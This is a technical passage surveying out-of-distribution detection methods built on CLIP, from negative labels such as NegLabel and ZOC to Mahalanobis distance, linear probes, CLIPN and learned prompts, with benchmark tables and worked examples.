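Fort and colleagues gave CLIP two lists of names, one for the known classes and one for the outside classes. They applied a single softmax across both lists and used the total probability of the known names as the score. The table shows the AUROC with and without the outside names.

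| Known classes | OOD images | Labels added | AUROC, known names only | AUROC, both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | the 10 class names | 69.49% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | the 100 class names | 89.17% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers (SVHN) | "number" | 93.05% | 99.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers (SVHN) | "number" | 96.90% | 99.95% |

The first two rows end at the same AUROC because the shares of the two lists sum to one. Swapping the known and outside classes therefore reverses both the ranking of the images and which images count as outside, so the AUROC does not change.

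The added text has to describe what the images show. When Fort and colleagues instead added "the opposite of" followed by each known name, AUROC was 61.37% for CIFAR-100 and 71.89% for CIFAR-10, worse than with the known names alone. CLIP learned from captions, which seldom mention what is missing from a picture. Some later methods therefore train special prompts to represent negations such as "not a cat".

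Negative labels also make the score depend on the overall level of the similarities, which MCM discards, because the known names now share the total with other labels. In the earlier brick wall example, "dog" got 99.3% with a similarity of only 0.10. Adding a label that fits the wall loosely, with a similarity of 0.15, would cut the combined share of "cat" and "dog" to 0.7%.

The temperature also matters. In *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on the usual ImageNet test, using the true names of the OOD classes as negative labels. FPR95 was 64.20% at a temperature of 1, which they say Fort and colleagues used, and 14.69% at 0.01.

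This looks like the reverse of what happened with MCM, which works well at a temperature of 1. The difference is that MCM picks out the best match before comparing it with the rest, while this score adds up all the known names. With *K* known names and *M* negative labels, the total share at temperature 1 is approximately

$$\frac{K}{K+M}+\frac{KM}{(K+M)^2}\left(\bar{s}_{\text{known}}-\bar{s}_{\text{neg}}\right)$$

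where the two *s̄* terms are the average similarities over each list. One strong match among a thousand names barely moves an average. At 0.01, the exponential makes the few strongest matches dominate the sum.

In *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021) call it impractical to assume that the outside classes are known, because people rarely know in advance what will turn up. Fort and colleagues had in mind applications where someone can name or describe the likely outliers but has no pictures of them. After a few months of uploads, the pet website might well list wolves, foxes and rabbits, but it could not list everything a visitor might send. Later methods look for negative labels without a list of the outside classes, and they differ mainly in where they get the words.

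### Words from a caption generator

ZOC, a method by Esmaeilpour and colleagues, generates new labels for every test image. It adds a text generator, trained on MS-COCO captions, to CLIP's image encoder. The generator writes a description of the image, and ZOC keeps the 35 most probable words at each position because a single best caption would offer too little variety. ZOC then compares the image with both these words and the known class names, and flags the image as unfamiliar if the generated words receive a large enough share of the softmax probability.

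ZOC can flag an unfamiliar image even if the generator does not produce the right name for it. In one example, the known classes include "airplane", "bird" and "cat", and the image shows a boat. The generated words do not include "boat", but some of them fit the image better than any known class name does, so ZOC flags it.

In tests that split datasets of small images into known and outside classes, ZOC reached an average AUROC of 91.0%, compared with 87.3% for CLIP's highest softmax value. The gain was similar on the harder splits, such as TinyImageNet with 20 known classes and 180 outside ones, where AUROC rose from 80.4% to 84.6%. A classifier that started from CLIP and trained on labelled images of the known classes matched ZOC on TinyImageNet and did slightly better on CIFAR-100.

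ZOC can wrongly flag images of known classes because it also generates words that fit them. Esmaeilpour and colleagues show a picture of an espresso, a known class, for which the generator produced "coffee". The new word took most of the probability, so ZOC flagged the image. This error is more likely when the list of known classes is long and detailed. Jiang and colleagues built a stronger version for ImageNet, in which the multimodal chat model LLaVA described the images and ChatGPT removed words similar to the known names. It still accepted 85.19% of OOD images as known, about twice as many as MCM.

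### Words from a dictionary

Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the negative labels once, before seeing any image. Their method, NegLabel, takes them from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large database of English words. This needs no training or images. On ImageNet, it takes a few minutes to prepare and about a millisecond per image to run.

#### Choosing the labels

A good negative label matches OOD images better than it matches images of known classes. Without images, NegLabel cannot measure this directly, so it looks for words whose text vectors are far from those of the known names. For each candidate word *w*, it computes

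$$d(w)=\text{percentile}_{5}\left\{-\cos(w,t_1),\ldots,-\cos(w,t_K)\right\}$$

and keeps the 10,000 words with the largest *d*. The smallest value in the list belongs to the known name closest to *w*. NegLabel uses the fifth percentile instead, so that one odd name on the known list cannot disqualify a good candidate. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this is roughly the distance to the 50th closest name.

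A word can therefore be almost identical to one known name and still qualify, as long as it is far from most of the others. Using the closest name would prevent this, but it gave a slightly worse overall result, with an FPR95 of 26.81% instead of 25.40%.

Jiang and colleagues varied the number of words and found that a word's distance alone does not make it a useful label. The table compares the farthest words with words drawn at random from WordNet.

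| Number of negative labels | FPR95, farthest words | FPR95, random words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.24% | 45.00% |
| 1,000 | 36.14% | 35.69% |
| 10,000 | 25.40% | 34.69% |
| 50,000 | 31.67% | 34.03% |

The 100 farthest words were nearly useless because they are far from everything, including OOD images. Results improve as the list grows to include words that describe OOD images, then worsen after about 10,000 words, when it starts to include words that also fit known classes. With random words, results level off early, at around 34%.

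#### The score

NegLabel uses the same total share as Fort and colleagues, with a temperature of 0.01:

$$S(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(v,t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(v,t_i)/\tau)+\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp(\cos(v,n_j)/\tau)}$$

Here *v* is the image vector, the *t*ᵢ are the known names and the *n*ⱼ are the negative labels. At low temperatures, MCM has trouble with a husky that matches both "husky" and "malamute", because the two names split the share between them. Adding up the shares of all the known names avoids this problem, since the total is the same however they are split.

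Suppose that a visitor to the pet website uploads a picture of something that is neither a cat nor a dog. Its similarity is 0.21 with "cat" and 0.20 with "dog", and there are three negative labels with similarities of 0.26, 0.18 and 0.17. Dividing every exponential by that of "cat" gives these values:

| Label | Similarity | Relative value at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| dog | 0.20 | 0.37 |
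| negative label A | 0.26 | 148.41 |
| negative label B | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| negative label C | 0.17 | 0.02 |

With the known names alone, "cat" gets 1.00 / 1.37 = 0.73, which could look fairly confident. With the negative labels added, all the known names together get 1.37 / 149.85, or about 0.01. Labels B and C have almost no effect, and nearly all of the change comes from label A, which scores 0.05 higher than "cat" and therefore gets 148 times as much weight.

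#### Grouping

A single strong match with a negative label can just as easily give an image of a known class a low score, and with 10,000 labels some accidental matches are likely. NegLabel therefore divides the labels into 100 groups of 100, computes a score with each group separately and averages the results. If a photograph of a dog happens to match one negative label, only that group's score drops sharply, and the average falls by about 0.01.

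The same averaging makes an OOD image that matches only one negative label look more like a known class. In the example above, putting each negative label in its own group gives scores of 0.01, 0.96 and 0.99, and the average rises from 0.01 to 0.65. Grouping therefore works only if an OOD image matches labels in many groups, which is plausible with thousands of labels but not with three. On ImageNet, grouping still lowered FPR95 from 28.19% to 25.40%, and results changed little between 50 and 1,000 groups.

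#### Why more labels should help

Jiang and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why a long list of negative labels helps. Each label is a yes-or-no test that an image passes if its similarity to the label exceeds a cutoff. An ID image passes each test with probability *p*₁ and an OOD image with a higher probability *p*₂. If the tests are independent, the number of matches among *M* labels follows a binomial distribution with mean *Mp* and standard deviation √(*Mp*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is *p*₁ or *p*₂. The detector flags images with many matches as OOD.

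As *M* grows, the gap between the two means grows in proportion to *M*, while the spread grows only with √*M*. The two distributions therefore overlap less and less. Approximating them by normal distributions gives

$$\text{FPR95}\approx\Phi\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}-\sqrt{M}\,(p_2-p_1)}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and 1.645 is the point below which 95% of it lies. If, say, an ID image matches 2% of the labels and an OOD image 3%, FPR95 is 52% with 500 labels, 31% with 1,000 and 0.3% with 5,000. Many weak clues add up to a strong one.

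The real detector levels off at around 25%, so the model is clearly too optimistic. Jiang and colleagues point out that later labels separate the two kinds of image less well, which shrinks *p*₂ − *p*₁, and that labels with overlapping meanings are not independent. Even if the correlation between tests is only 0.001, no number of labels can do better than 1,000 independent ones, and FPR95 in this example never falls below about 31%. OOD images also differ from one another. If no word on the list describes an image, its *p*₂ is no higher than *p*₁, and adding more labels of the same kind won't help to detect it.

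Jiang and colleagues also tested the simplified detector, which counts the negative labels with a similarity of at least 0.25, without using the known names. It accepted only 3.47% of the iNaturalist plants but 89.44% of the scenes from Places. Counting matches therefore explains part of NegLabel's success, but the comparison with the known names is essential for most kinds of image.

#### Results on ImageNet

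On the usual ImageNet test with CLIP-B, NegLabel reached an average AUROC of 94.21% and MCM reached 90.82%. The table gives the FPR95 for each collection and the result of using the true names of the outside classes.

| Collection | MCM | NegLabel | True outside names |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 32.20% | 1.91% | 1.47% |
| SUN | 38.80% | 20.53% | 7.11% |
| Places | 46.20% | 35.59% | 25.32% |
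| Textures | 58.50% | 43.56% | 24.88% |
| Average | 43.93% | 25.40% | 14.69% |

For plants, the dictionary did almost as well as the true names. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the contrast between iNaturalist's plants and ImageNet's many animals and foods. Scenes are harder because a picture of a forest or a street usually contains other things, some of which may belong to known classes. Even with the true names, about a quarter of the textures and a quarter of the Places scenes went undetected, so better vocabulary would not solve the whole problem.

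Part of the gain comes from the wording around each label. NegLabel's result uses the phrase "The nice ...", which Jiang and colleagues chose after comparing eight wordings on the same four collections. With "A photo of a ...", which is close to MCM's wording, NegLabel's FPR95 was 36.78%, and its lead over MCM fell from 19 percentage points to about 7.

The choice of dictionary matters even more. Jiang and colleagues got an FPR95 of 47.78% when they drew their candidates from English Wikipedia titles and 54.65% with French titles, both worse than MCM. With a large English word list, they got 30.59%.

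WordNet may well list many of the OOD classes, so the detector may be given their names in advance. Jiang and colleagues consider this fair if the dictionary is large enough, and compare it with zero-shot classification, where CLIP may have seen similar images in training. This seems right for a practical detector, because the website can use the same dictionary. But the result is then little evidence of how well the method detects images that have no common name, such as a screenshot of an unfamiliar app or a new kind of product.

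NegLabel's advantage over MCM was largest when known classes appeared in an unusual style. When the ID images were black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes, MCM's FPR95 rose to 70.13%, while NegLabel's was 27.42%. A sketch of a dog may match several breeds about equally well, which lowers MCM's score, but it still matches those breeds better than it matches unrelated words.

The improvement was smaller when the known and unknown classes were similar. With 100 ImageNet classes as known and ten others as OOD, FPR95 fell from 60.00% to 40.20%. NegLabel avoids words close to the known names by design, but those are often the words that would describe a near-OOD image. For the pet website, it might exclude "wolf" as too close to "dog".

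### Lookalikes, neutral phrases and test images

EOE (2024), short for "envisioning outlier exposure", gets such close words by asking a language model to name classes that look like the known classes but are not among them. Given "dog", the model might suggest "wolf" or "fox". Like NegLabel, EOE needs only the known names, so the website could prepare the labels before anyone uploads a picture. However, a lookalike label may also match many images of the known class it resembles.

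Concept Matching with Agent (CMA) goes the other way and adds text that describes nothing in particular. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Matching with Agent for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that a long sentence mentioning no concrete object matched pictures without a suitable known name better than the known names did. A picture of a cat, by contrast, still matched "cat" best. CMA therefore adds about as many neutral phrases as there are known names and computes

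$$S_{\text{CMA}}(x)=\frac{\max_{i\le K}\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{2K}\exp(s_i/\tau)}$$

where the first *K* similarities belong to known names and the rest to neutral phrases. The maximum covers only the known names, so a neutral phrase can lower the score but cannot become the answer. In effect, the phrases set a minimum level that a known name has to beat.

Lee and colleagues also found that CLIP tends to give longer texts higher similarities, and that words for colour or shape can change the match considerably. They use the known names without "a photo of a" to make them more distinct from the neutral phrases. They report better results than both zero-shot and trained methods on ImageNet.

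Even meaningless text can match some unfamiliar images better than any known class name does. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) added random strings of two to eight letters, such as "braxl", to the class names and rejected any image that matched one of these strings best. They tested each of 50,000 ImageNet images twice, once with all 1,000 class names and once with the correct name removed. In the second test every known name is wrong, so CLIP should reject every image.

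Adding 2,500 random strings reduced the number of images to which CLIP gave a wrong known name from all 50,000 to 35,092. It also lowered CLIP's accuracy with the full list of names from 62.1% to 57.3%. With ImageBind, a similar model, errors fell to 22,872 and accuracy fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. For CLIP, the strings mostly removed low-confidence errors, which a threshold on the softmax value could also have caught. For ImageBind, they also removed some confident errors.

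Other methods adapt the labels to incoming images. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) describes AdaNeg as an extension of NegLabel that adapts during testing. ANTS (2026) collects test images that seem likely to be OOD, has a multimodal chat model describe them, and uses the descriptions as negative labels. For near-OOD images, it also has the model suggest names that resemble the known classes most similar to recent test images. If visitors to the pet website began uploading pictures of wolves, the list could grow to include wolves even if no one had predicted those uploads.

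This reduces the problem of guessing in advance, but it makes each image's score depend on the images before it. If the collection includes photographs of known classes by mistake, their descriptions could count against later photographs of the same classes. A stream with almost no OOD images would be hard to handle, because mistakes could make up much of the collection.

### Negative labels that fit known classes

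All these methods assume that images of known classes match the negative labels poorly. Ansari and colleagues found many exceptions when they examined the labels of CSP, a successor to NegLabel. CSP combines adjectives with general nouns such as "item" and "creature", so one label can cover a broad range of things. The table shows four ImageNet pictures that CSP wrongly flagged.

| Picture | Known name and similarity | Negative label and similarity |
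|---|---|---|
| Daisy | daisy, 0.319 | blue-eyed african daisy, 0.348 |
| Beach | beach, 0.275 | costa rica, 0.315 |
| Bee on a flower | bee, 0.302 | tickseed sunflower, 0.319 |
| Leaf-shaped necklace | necklace, 0.289 | pinnate-leaved item, 0.291 |

The negative label for the daisy is a kind of daisy. Ansari and colleagues note that CLIP tends to give specific terms higher similarities than general ones. This fits the earlier axolotl example, in which a rare word had a much higher ratio than a common one. At a temperature of 0.01, a similarity lead of 0.029 gives the wrong label 18 times the share of the right one.

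NegLabel's percentile rule probably makes such errors more likely. "African daisy" is close to "daisy" but far from most other ImageNet class names, so its distance to the 50th closest name can be large.

The name "Costa Rica" causes a different problem. The picture was not taken there, but the country is known for its beaches, so its name probably often accompanies beach pictures in CLIP's training data. WordNet contains many names of people, places and organisations that can cause similar errors.

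Ansari and colleagues remove both kinds of label by using a language model to check whether each negative label is a proper noun and whether it is a subcategory of any of the ten closest known names. This removed 1,749 proper nouns, about a fifth of the list, and 307 subcategories, such as "tandoor" under "stove". They found WordNet's own hierarchy of categories unreliable for this purpose. For example, it places "african daisy" beside "daisy" rather than beneath it.

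Filtering cannot help with the bee, because the flower really is in the picture and "tickseed sunflower" is a perfectly reasonable negative label. Here Ansari and colleagues join the two names and compare the image with "bee and tickseed sunflower". The similarity rises from 0.319 for the flower alone to 0.344, which suggests that the bee is there too. For the five best known names and the five best negative labels, they compute

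$$S_{\text{MM}}(x)=\max_{i,j}\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)+\exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

where *s*ⱼ is the similarity with negative label *j* alone and *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity with the joined text. They then add twice this value to the NegLabel score.

The margin is narrow, however. In one of their OOD examples, joining the names also raised the similarity, by 0.0158, giving an *S*_MM of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the bee. Lee and colleagues found that CLIP favours longer texts, so some of the rise may be unrelated to the image's content.

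Ansari and colleagues tested the complete method, NegRefine, on four image collections, avoiding other popular ones that contain many images of ImageNet's own classes. Average FPR95 was 52.59% for MCM, 35.11% for NegLabel, 34.47% for CSP and 30.12% for NegRefine. Filtering the labels without using the joined texts gave 31.88%. Most of the improvement since MCM came from adding negative labels, and cleaning up the list helped less. On NINCO, the hardest of the four collections, NegRefine still accepted 61.96% of OOD images.

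### Why a longer list can also do harm

Miller and colleagues tested the effect of giving models such as CLIP more class names. They added WordNet classes that were related to ImageNet's classes, but not too closely. Each new class shared a grandparent in the hierarchy with an existing class but not a parent. As the list grew, the models classified fewer images correctly and became worse at separating correct answers from errors on images whose class was missing. They concluded that using a whole vocabulary of names may not be a feasible way to avoid the problem of unknown classes.

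This seems to contradict NegLabel, which improves detection by adding 10,000 words. One difference is that Miller and colleagues deliberately added relatives of the known classes, while NegLabel keeps only the words farthest from them, about 15% of the candidates according to Ansari and colleagues. A photograph of a known dog breed may well match the name of a related animal better than the breed's own name, but it is unlikely to match a term from chemistry.

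The two experiments also use the added names differently. Miller and colleagues treated them as further classes to recognise, so assigning a known image to one of them was a mistake, and an unknown image could be given more wrong names. In NegLabel, the added names affect only whether the detector accepts an image. The label still comes from the known names alone, so adding names doesn't change which one CLIP picks, though a poor negative label can make the detector reject a known image, such as one of a dog.

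The test images also differ. When Miller and colleagues removed an image's correct name, 999 other ImageNet names remained, often including closely related ones. NegLabel's main test uses images of plants, scenes and textures, for which a dictionary contains many words that fit far better than any known name.

NegLabel's results show a milder form of the same harm. When its list grew from 10,000 words to 50,000, the added words were closer to the known names, and FPR95 rose from 25.40% to 31.67%. On this test, the longer, less selective list still did better than MCM, which adds no words and had an FPR95 of 43.93%.

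## Using example images and extra training

MCM and the negative-label methods need only words, but the pet website probably also has thousands of labelled photographs of cats and dogs. It could compare new uploads with those photographs, or use them to train a small addition to CLIP. Both approaches can work better than using class names alone, but neither does so reliably.

### Comparing images with images

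MCM represents each class with a single point, called a prototype, which is the class's text vector. With labelled photographs, the prototype can instead be the average of the class's image vectors. Ming and colleagues compared the two options on the same CLIP-B image encoder, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known classes. MCM with text prototypes reached an average AUROC of 90.77%, compared with 73.14% for Mahalanobis distance with image prototypes.

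Mahalanobis distance allows for how much images of one class normally vary. For an image vector *z* and a class *c*, its square is

$$\text{MD}_c(z)=(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

where μ_c is the average vector of the class and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how image vectors spread around their class averages. The detection score is minus the value for the nearest class. Suppose that photographs of dogs have a standard deviation of 10 along a direction related to lighting and 1 along a direction related to the shape of the head. A gap of 10 in lighting then counts no more than a gap of 1 in head shape.

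The low figure seems to say more about this distance than about image prototypes. Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested ViT-G, a CLIP model with a far larger image encoder. They also tried the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the image's distance from the average of all the training images:

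$$S_{\text{RMD}}(z)=-\min_c\left(\text{MD}_c(z)-\text{MD}_0(z)\right)$$

MD₀ uses the overall average and covariance, ignoring class labels. In a direction that has nothing to do with class, the two distances are nearly equal and cancel out, so an unusually dark photograph of a dog no longer looks unfamiliar just because it is dark. On four tests, the relative distance raised AUROC by an average of 10.75 percentage points over the plain distance, and it beat Adaloglou and colleagues' reproduction of MCM on all four.

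How well the plain distance works also depends heavily on the encoder. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) attribute the uneven results to differences in the lengths of image vectors, which violate the assumption that each class follows a normal distribution with the same covariance. Scaling every vector to length 1 consistently improved detection across 44 models.

Image prototypes sometimes do better than MCM, even with the plain distance. In the test with misleading backgrounds, Ming and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 2.21% of the birdless images, compared with 5.87% for MCM. But when they used ten ImageNet classes as known and twenty similar ones as OOD, it wrongly accepted 78.32% of the OOD images, compared with 5.00% for MCM.

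A detector can also combine image and text prototypes. CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy somewhat separate regions of their shared space, which researchers call the modality gap. *Mitigating the Modality Gap* (2025) argues that an unfamiliar image can therefore lie close to a class's text vector without resembling the class. Adding image prototypes improved detection with 100 ImageNet classes.

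### Training one layer and choosing the score

The simplest way to train on labelled images is a linear probe. The encoder stays fixed, and a single new layer learns to turn each image vector into one number per class, called a logit. Ming and colleagues trained such a layer on CLIP-L's features with ImageNet's labels. Accuracy rose from 73.28% to 84.12%, but the effect on detection depended on the score. AUROC was 93.50% with the energy score but only 85.68% with the highest softmax value (MSP), well below the 91.49% that MCM achieved without training.

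The energy score adds up the exponentials of all the logits *z*ᵢ and takes the logarithm:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x)=T\log\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(z_i/T)$$

The temperature *T* is usually 1. Unlike MSP, the energy score depends on the overall level of the logits. Suppose a photograph of a dog gets logits of 12 for "dog" and 7 for "cat", and a brick wall gets 3 and −2. MSP is 99.3% for both, while the energy score is about 12 for the dog and 3 for the wall.

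Without training, the energy score instead does worse than MCM. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, measured an average FPR95 of 54.80% for energy on a CLIP-B model, compared with the 42.74% that Ming and colleagues reported for MCM. Ming and colleagues attribute the difference to the training loss. CLIP's raw similarities are close together, and MCM's softmax widens the gap between the best-matching name and the others. A trained classifier has already learned to raise the correct logit and lower the others, so a further softmax mostly makes it overconfident.

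Training the layer with a classification loss does not guarantee that the energy score will work. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not directly teach the layer to give unfamiliar images low logits overall. The layer often does so in practice, but the energy score still needs testing on each new task.

The table shows how Adaloglou and colleagues' results on ViT-G varied with the data and the score. NINCO is a collection of images that people checked to make sure none shows an ImageNet class.

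| Method | Data from the known classes | AUROC, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | AUROC, ImageNet against NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM (reproduction) | names | 94.2% | 83.4% |
| Similarity to the nearest training image | unlabelled images | 87.6% | 84.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | labelled images | 73.1% | 81.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | labelled images | 96.3% | 89.3% |
| Linear probe, MSP | labelled images | 94.1% | 89.1% |
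| Linear probe, energy | labelled images | 96.3% | 90.4% |
| Linear probe, energy | a few labelled images | 90.9% | 83.0% |
| Pseudo-label probe, energy | names and unlabelled images | 95.0% | 88.7% |

The linear probe and the relative distance performed about equally well with full training sets, which means that much of the benefit was available without training anything. With only a few labelled images, the probe did slightly worse than MCM on both tests.

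The method in the last row avoids the need for labelling. CLIP assigns each unlabelled training image the class name that matches it best, and the linear layer then trains on these guesses. On NINCO, this gave most of the benefit of real labels. It worked less well with the smaller CLIP-B, whose guesses are less accurate, improving detection of plants but lowering AUROC on SUN scenes from 91.93% to 88.69%.

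Adaloglou and colleagues also advise against retraining the whole encoder. On ViT-H, another large CLIP model, a linear probe beat full fine-tuning by an average of 7.34 points of AUROC. This comparison favours the probe because the probe used the energy score while the fine-tuned models used MSP. A fairer comparison used energy for both, on three models trained on a larger set of ImageNet labels instead of captions. Fine-tuning lowered their AUROC on NINCO by 3.0 to 6.6 points.

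### A second text encoder that learns "no"

CLIP handles negation badly, which is why adding "the opposite of" to class names did not help in the earlier experiments. Wang and colleagues' method, CLIPN, adds a second text encoder trained to represent phrases such as "a photo without a dog". This encoder starts as a copy of CLIP's text encoder, and the rest of CLIP stays fixed during training.

Training uses ordinary captioned images from the web. For each caption *j*, CLIPN builds a negated version, with a learned phrase in place of words like "a photo without". If *t*ⱼ is the vector of the caption and *n*ⱼ that of its negation, the probability that the negation fits image *i* better is

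$$p^{\text{no}}_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\cos(v_i,n_j)/\tau)}{\exp(\cos(v_i,t_j)/\tau)+\exp(\cos(v_i,n_j)/\tau)}$$

The training loss pushes this value towards 0 when caption *j* belongs to image *i*, and towards 1 when it belongs to another image. These targets are sometimes wrong. For example, if two images in a batch both show dogs, training treats "no dog" as true of each image when it is paired with the other's caption. Another loss pushes each caption and its negation in opposite directions, which raised AUROC by about two points.

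Once trained, CLIPN needs only the names of the known classes. Suppose that a wolf on the pet website gets an ordinary softmax share of 0.73 for "dog" and 0.27 for "cat", with "no" probabilities of 0.60 and 0.95. Wang and colleagues propose two decision rules:

- **Competing-to-win** checks only the best class. "No dog" has a probability of 0.60 and "dog" has 0.40, so the detector rejects the image.
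- **Agreeing-to-differ** multiplies each class's share by its probability of "yes" and gives whatever is left to an unknown class. The unknown class gets 1 − (0.73 × 0.40 + 0.27 × 0.05) = 0.69. This is less than the 0.73 for "dog", so the detector accepts the image.

Neither rule needs a threshold, but Wang and colleagues computed AUROC by applying thresholds to the rules' underlying scores. On the usual ImageNet test, agreeing-to-differ reached an AUROC of 93.10%, compared with 90.76% for MCM and 86.35% for competing-to-win. But both rules had a lower FPR95 than MCM, at 31.10% for agreeing-to-differ and 38.59% for competing-to-win, compared with 42.74%.

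CLIPN needs to be trained only once. Anyone can then use it with a new list of classes, so adding rabbits to the website would still mean adding one word to the list. But Wang and colleagues are unsure whether it works on specialised images, such as medical scans and satellite pictures.

### Prompts learned from a few images

Prompt learning trains even less of the model. CoOp, the method most others build on, replaces the words "a photo of a" with a short sequence of vectors, typically 16, that need not correspond to real words. Training adjusts these vectors so that a few labelled images match their class names better, while both encoders stay fixed.

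Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *LoCoOp*, noticed a side effect. If most training photographs of dogs show grass, CoOp also draws the text vector for "dog" towards grass, and an empty lawn can then look like a dog. LoCoOp uses the backgrounds of the training images as examples of unfamiliar content:

1. Like GL-MCM, it compares each region of the image with the class names, and it ranks the names by how well they match.
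2. If the image's true class is not among the top 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 names for a region, LoCoOp treats that region as background.
3. Training then pushes the softmax values for background regions towards an even spread over all the classes, so that no class name matches grass particularly well.

The method therefore gets examples of unfamiliar content without collecting any OOD images. On ImageNet, the cutoff of 200 can change a lot with little effect on the results, but the rule suits long lists of class names. If the list had only "cat" and "dog", a patch of sofa in a photograph of a dog would count as background only if it matched "cat" better than "dog".

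The table gives Miyai and colleagues' average FPR95 on the usual ImageNet test, with either MCM or GL-MCM as the score.

| Method | Labelled images per class | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training | 0 | 42.82% | 35.47% |
| CoOp | 1 | 44.81% | 36.58% |
| LoCoOp | 1 | 40.17% | 33.52% |
| CoOp | 16 | 36.83% | 30.67% |
| LoCoOp | 16 | 33.98% | 28.66% |

With one image per class, CoOp made detection slightly worse, while LoCoOp improved it a little. With four images per class, LoCoOp achieved most of its gain, reaching an FPR95 of 29.61% under GL-MCM. However, NegLabel reached 25.40% on the same four collections using a dictionary and no example images.

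NegPrompt combines the two ideas by learning its negative labels. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, first train an ordinary prompt with CoOp and then freeze it. They then learn two more phrases that act roughly like "not a" in front of each class name. Training has three aims:

- Images of known classes should match all the negative prompts about equally, so that none of these prompts fits them especially well.
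- Each negative prompt should stay fairly close to the ordinary prompt for its class. Otherwise it could drift far from every image, like NegLabel's 100 farthest words.
- The negative prompts for a class should differ from each other.

The score is the highest softmax value among the ordinary prompts, where the softmax also includes the negative prompts. With 16 images per class, average FPR95 was 23.01%. Learning all the prompts at once instead of in two stages raised it to about 90%.

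Li and colleagues also tested four harder splits of ImageNet, such as half of the hunting dogs against other four-legged animals. Average FPR95 was 25.83% for MCM, 34.15% for LoCoOp and 8.18% for NegPrompt. A much simpler score, the highest logit without a softmax, reached 11.55%, so most of NegPrompt's lead over MCM on these splits did not require learned negatives.

### Newer methods from 2025 and 2026

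*△Energy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that needs no training, and then a way to train for it. The score measures how much the energy falls when the highest similarity is set to zero. If one class name accounts for nearly all the energy, removing it causes a large fall, which suggests that the image belongs to a known class.

At CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, this is closely related to the ordinary softmax. If the best name has a softmax share *p*₁, the fall in energy is almost exactly −log(1 − *p*₁), which ranks images in the same order as *p*₁ itself. The important difference is that Zhu and colleagues average the falls for the two best names:

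$$\Delta E\approx-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log(1-p_1)+\log(1-p_2)\right]$$

This helps with the husky from the earlier example, which matches both "husky" and "malamute". Its two shares of 0.50 give a score of 0.69, while the unfamiliar image's single share of 0.60 gives 0.46, so the husky now correctly ranks higher.

Zhu and colleagues prove that their score accepts no more OOD images than MCM if the best similarity is at most τ log 2. At the temperature they use, that limit is about 0.007, while CLIP's similarities are usually between 0.1 and 0.3. The theorem therefore does not apply to their experiments, and only the experimental results support the score.

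In one of these experiments, 40% of ImageNet's classes were known and the rest were OOD. FPR95 was 46.40% for the new score and 53.34% for MCM. CLIPN and NegLabel, which beat MCM on the usual test, did worse than MCM here, at 64.37% and 77.31%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that methods like NegLabel assume OOD images look clearly different from known ones, which is not true when both come from ImageNet.

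Their training method learns a prompt as CoOp does, but with an extra loss. For each training image, the method keeps the parts of the image vector that contribute most to the match with the best name and sets the rest to zero. The loss favors prompts for which the energy score stays high after this masking. This is meant to make the match depend on the object itself, so that it holds when the style or background changes.

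*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to describe what separates similar classes. For example, "a photo of a tiger, which has striped fur" is a positive prompt for tigers, and "a photo of a wolf, which has no striped fur" is a negative prompt for wolves. Unlike NegPrompt's negative prompts, these negative prompts describe a known class by what it lacks, so images of wolves should match the wolf prompt.

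After adjusting these prompts on labelled images, they train a graph network that passes information between the prompts and small patches of each image. At test time, the network takes only the image as input, and the detector uses an energy score. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the version with prompts from GPT-4o averaged 93.80% AUROC over four OOD collections, compared with about 90.6% for NegPrompt. On CIFAR-10, the near-OOD collection, AUROC rose only from 88.53% to 89.63%.

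Most of the benefit seems to come from the graph network. Without it, the method did slightly worse than CLIPN. Encoder size may matter more, since a plain linear probe on ViT-G reached 96.3% on the same pair of datasets.

### The costs of training

Some trained detectors are easier to extend to new classes than others. A linear probe has one output per class, so adding rabbits to the pet website means collecting photographs of rabbits and training again. Learned prompts can be attached to new class names, but they do not always transfer well. When Li and colleagues trained on images from 10% of ImageNet's classes and tested on all of them, NegPrompt's FPR95 rose only from 23.01% to 25.86%. LoCoOp's rose from 28.66% to 37.09%, slightly worse than GL-MCM, which needs no training.

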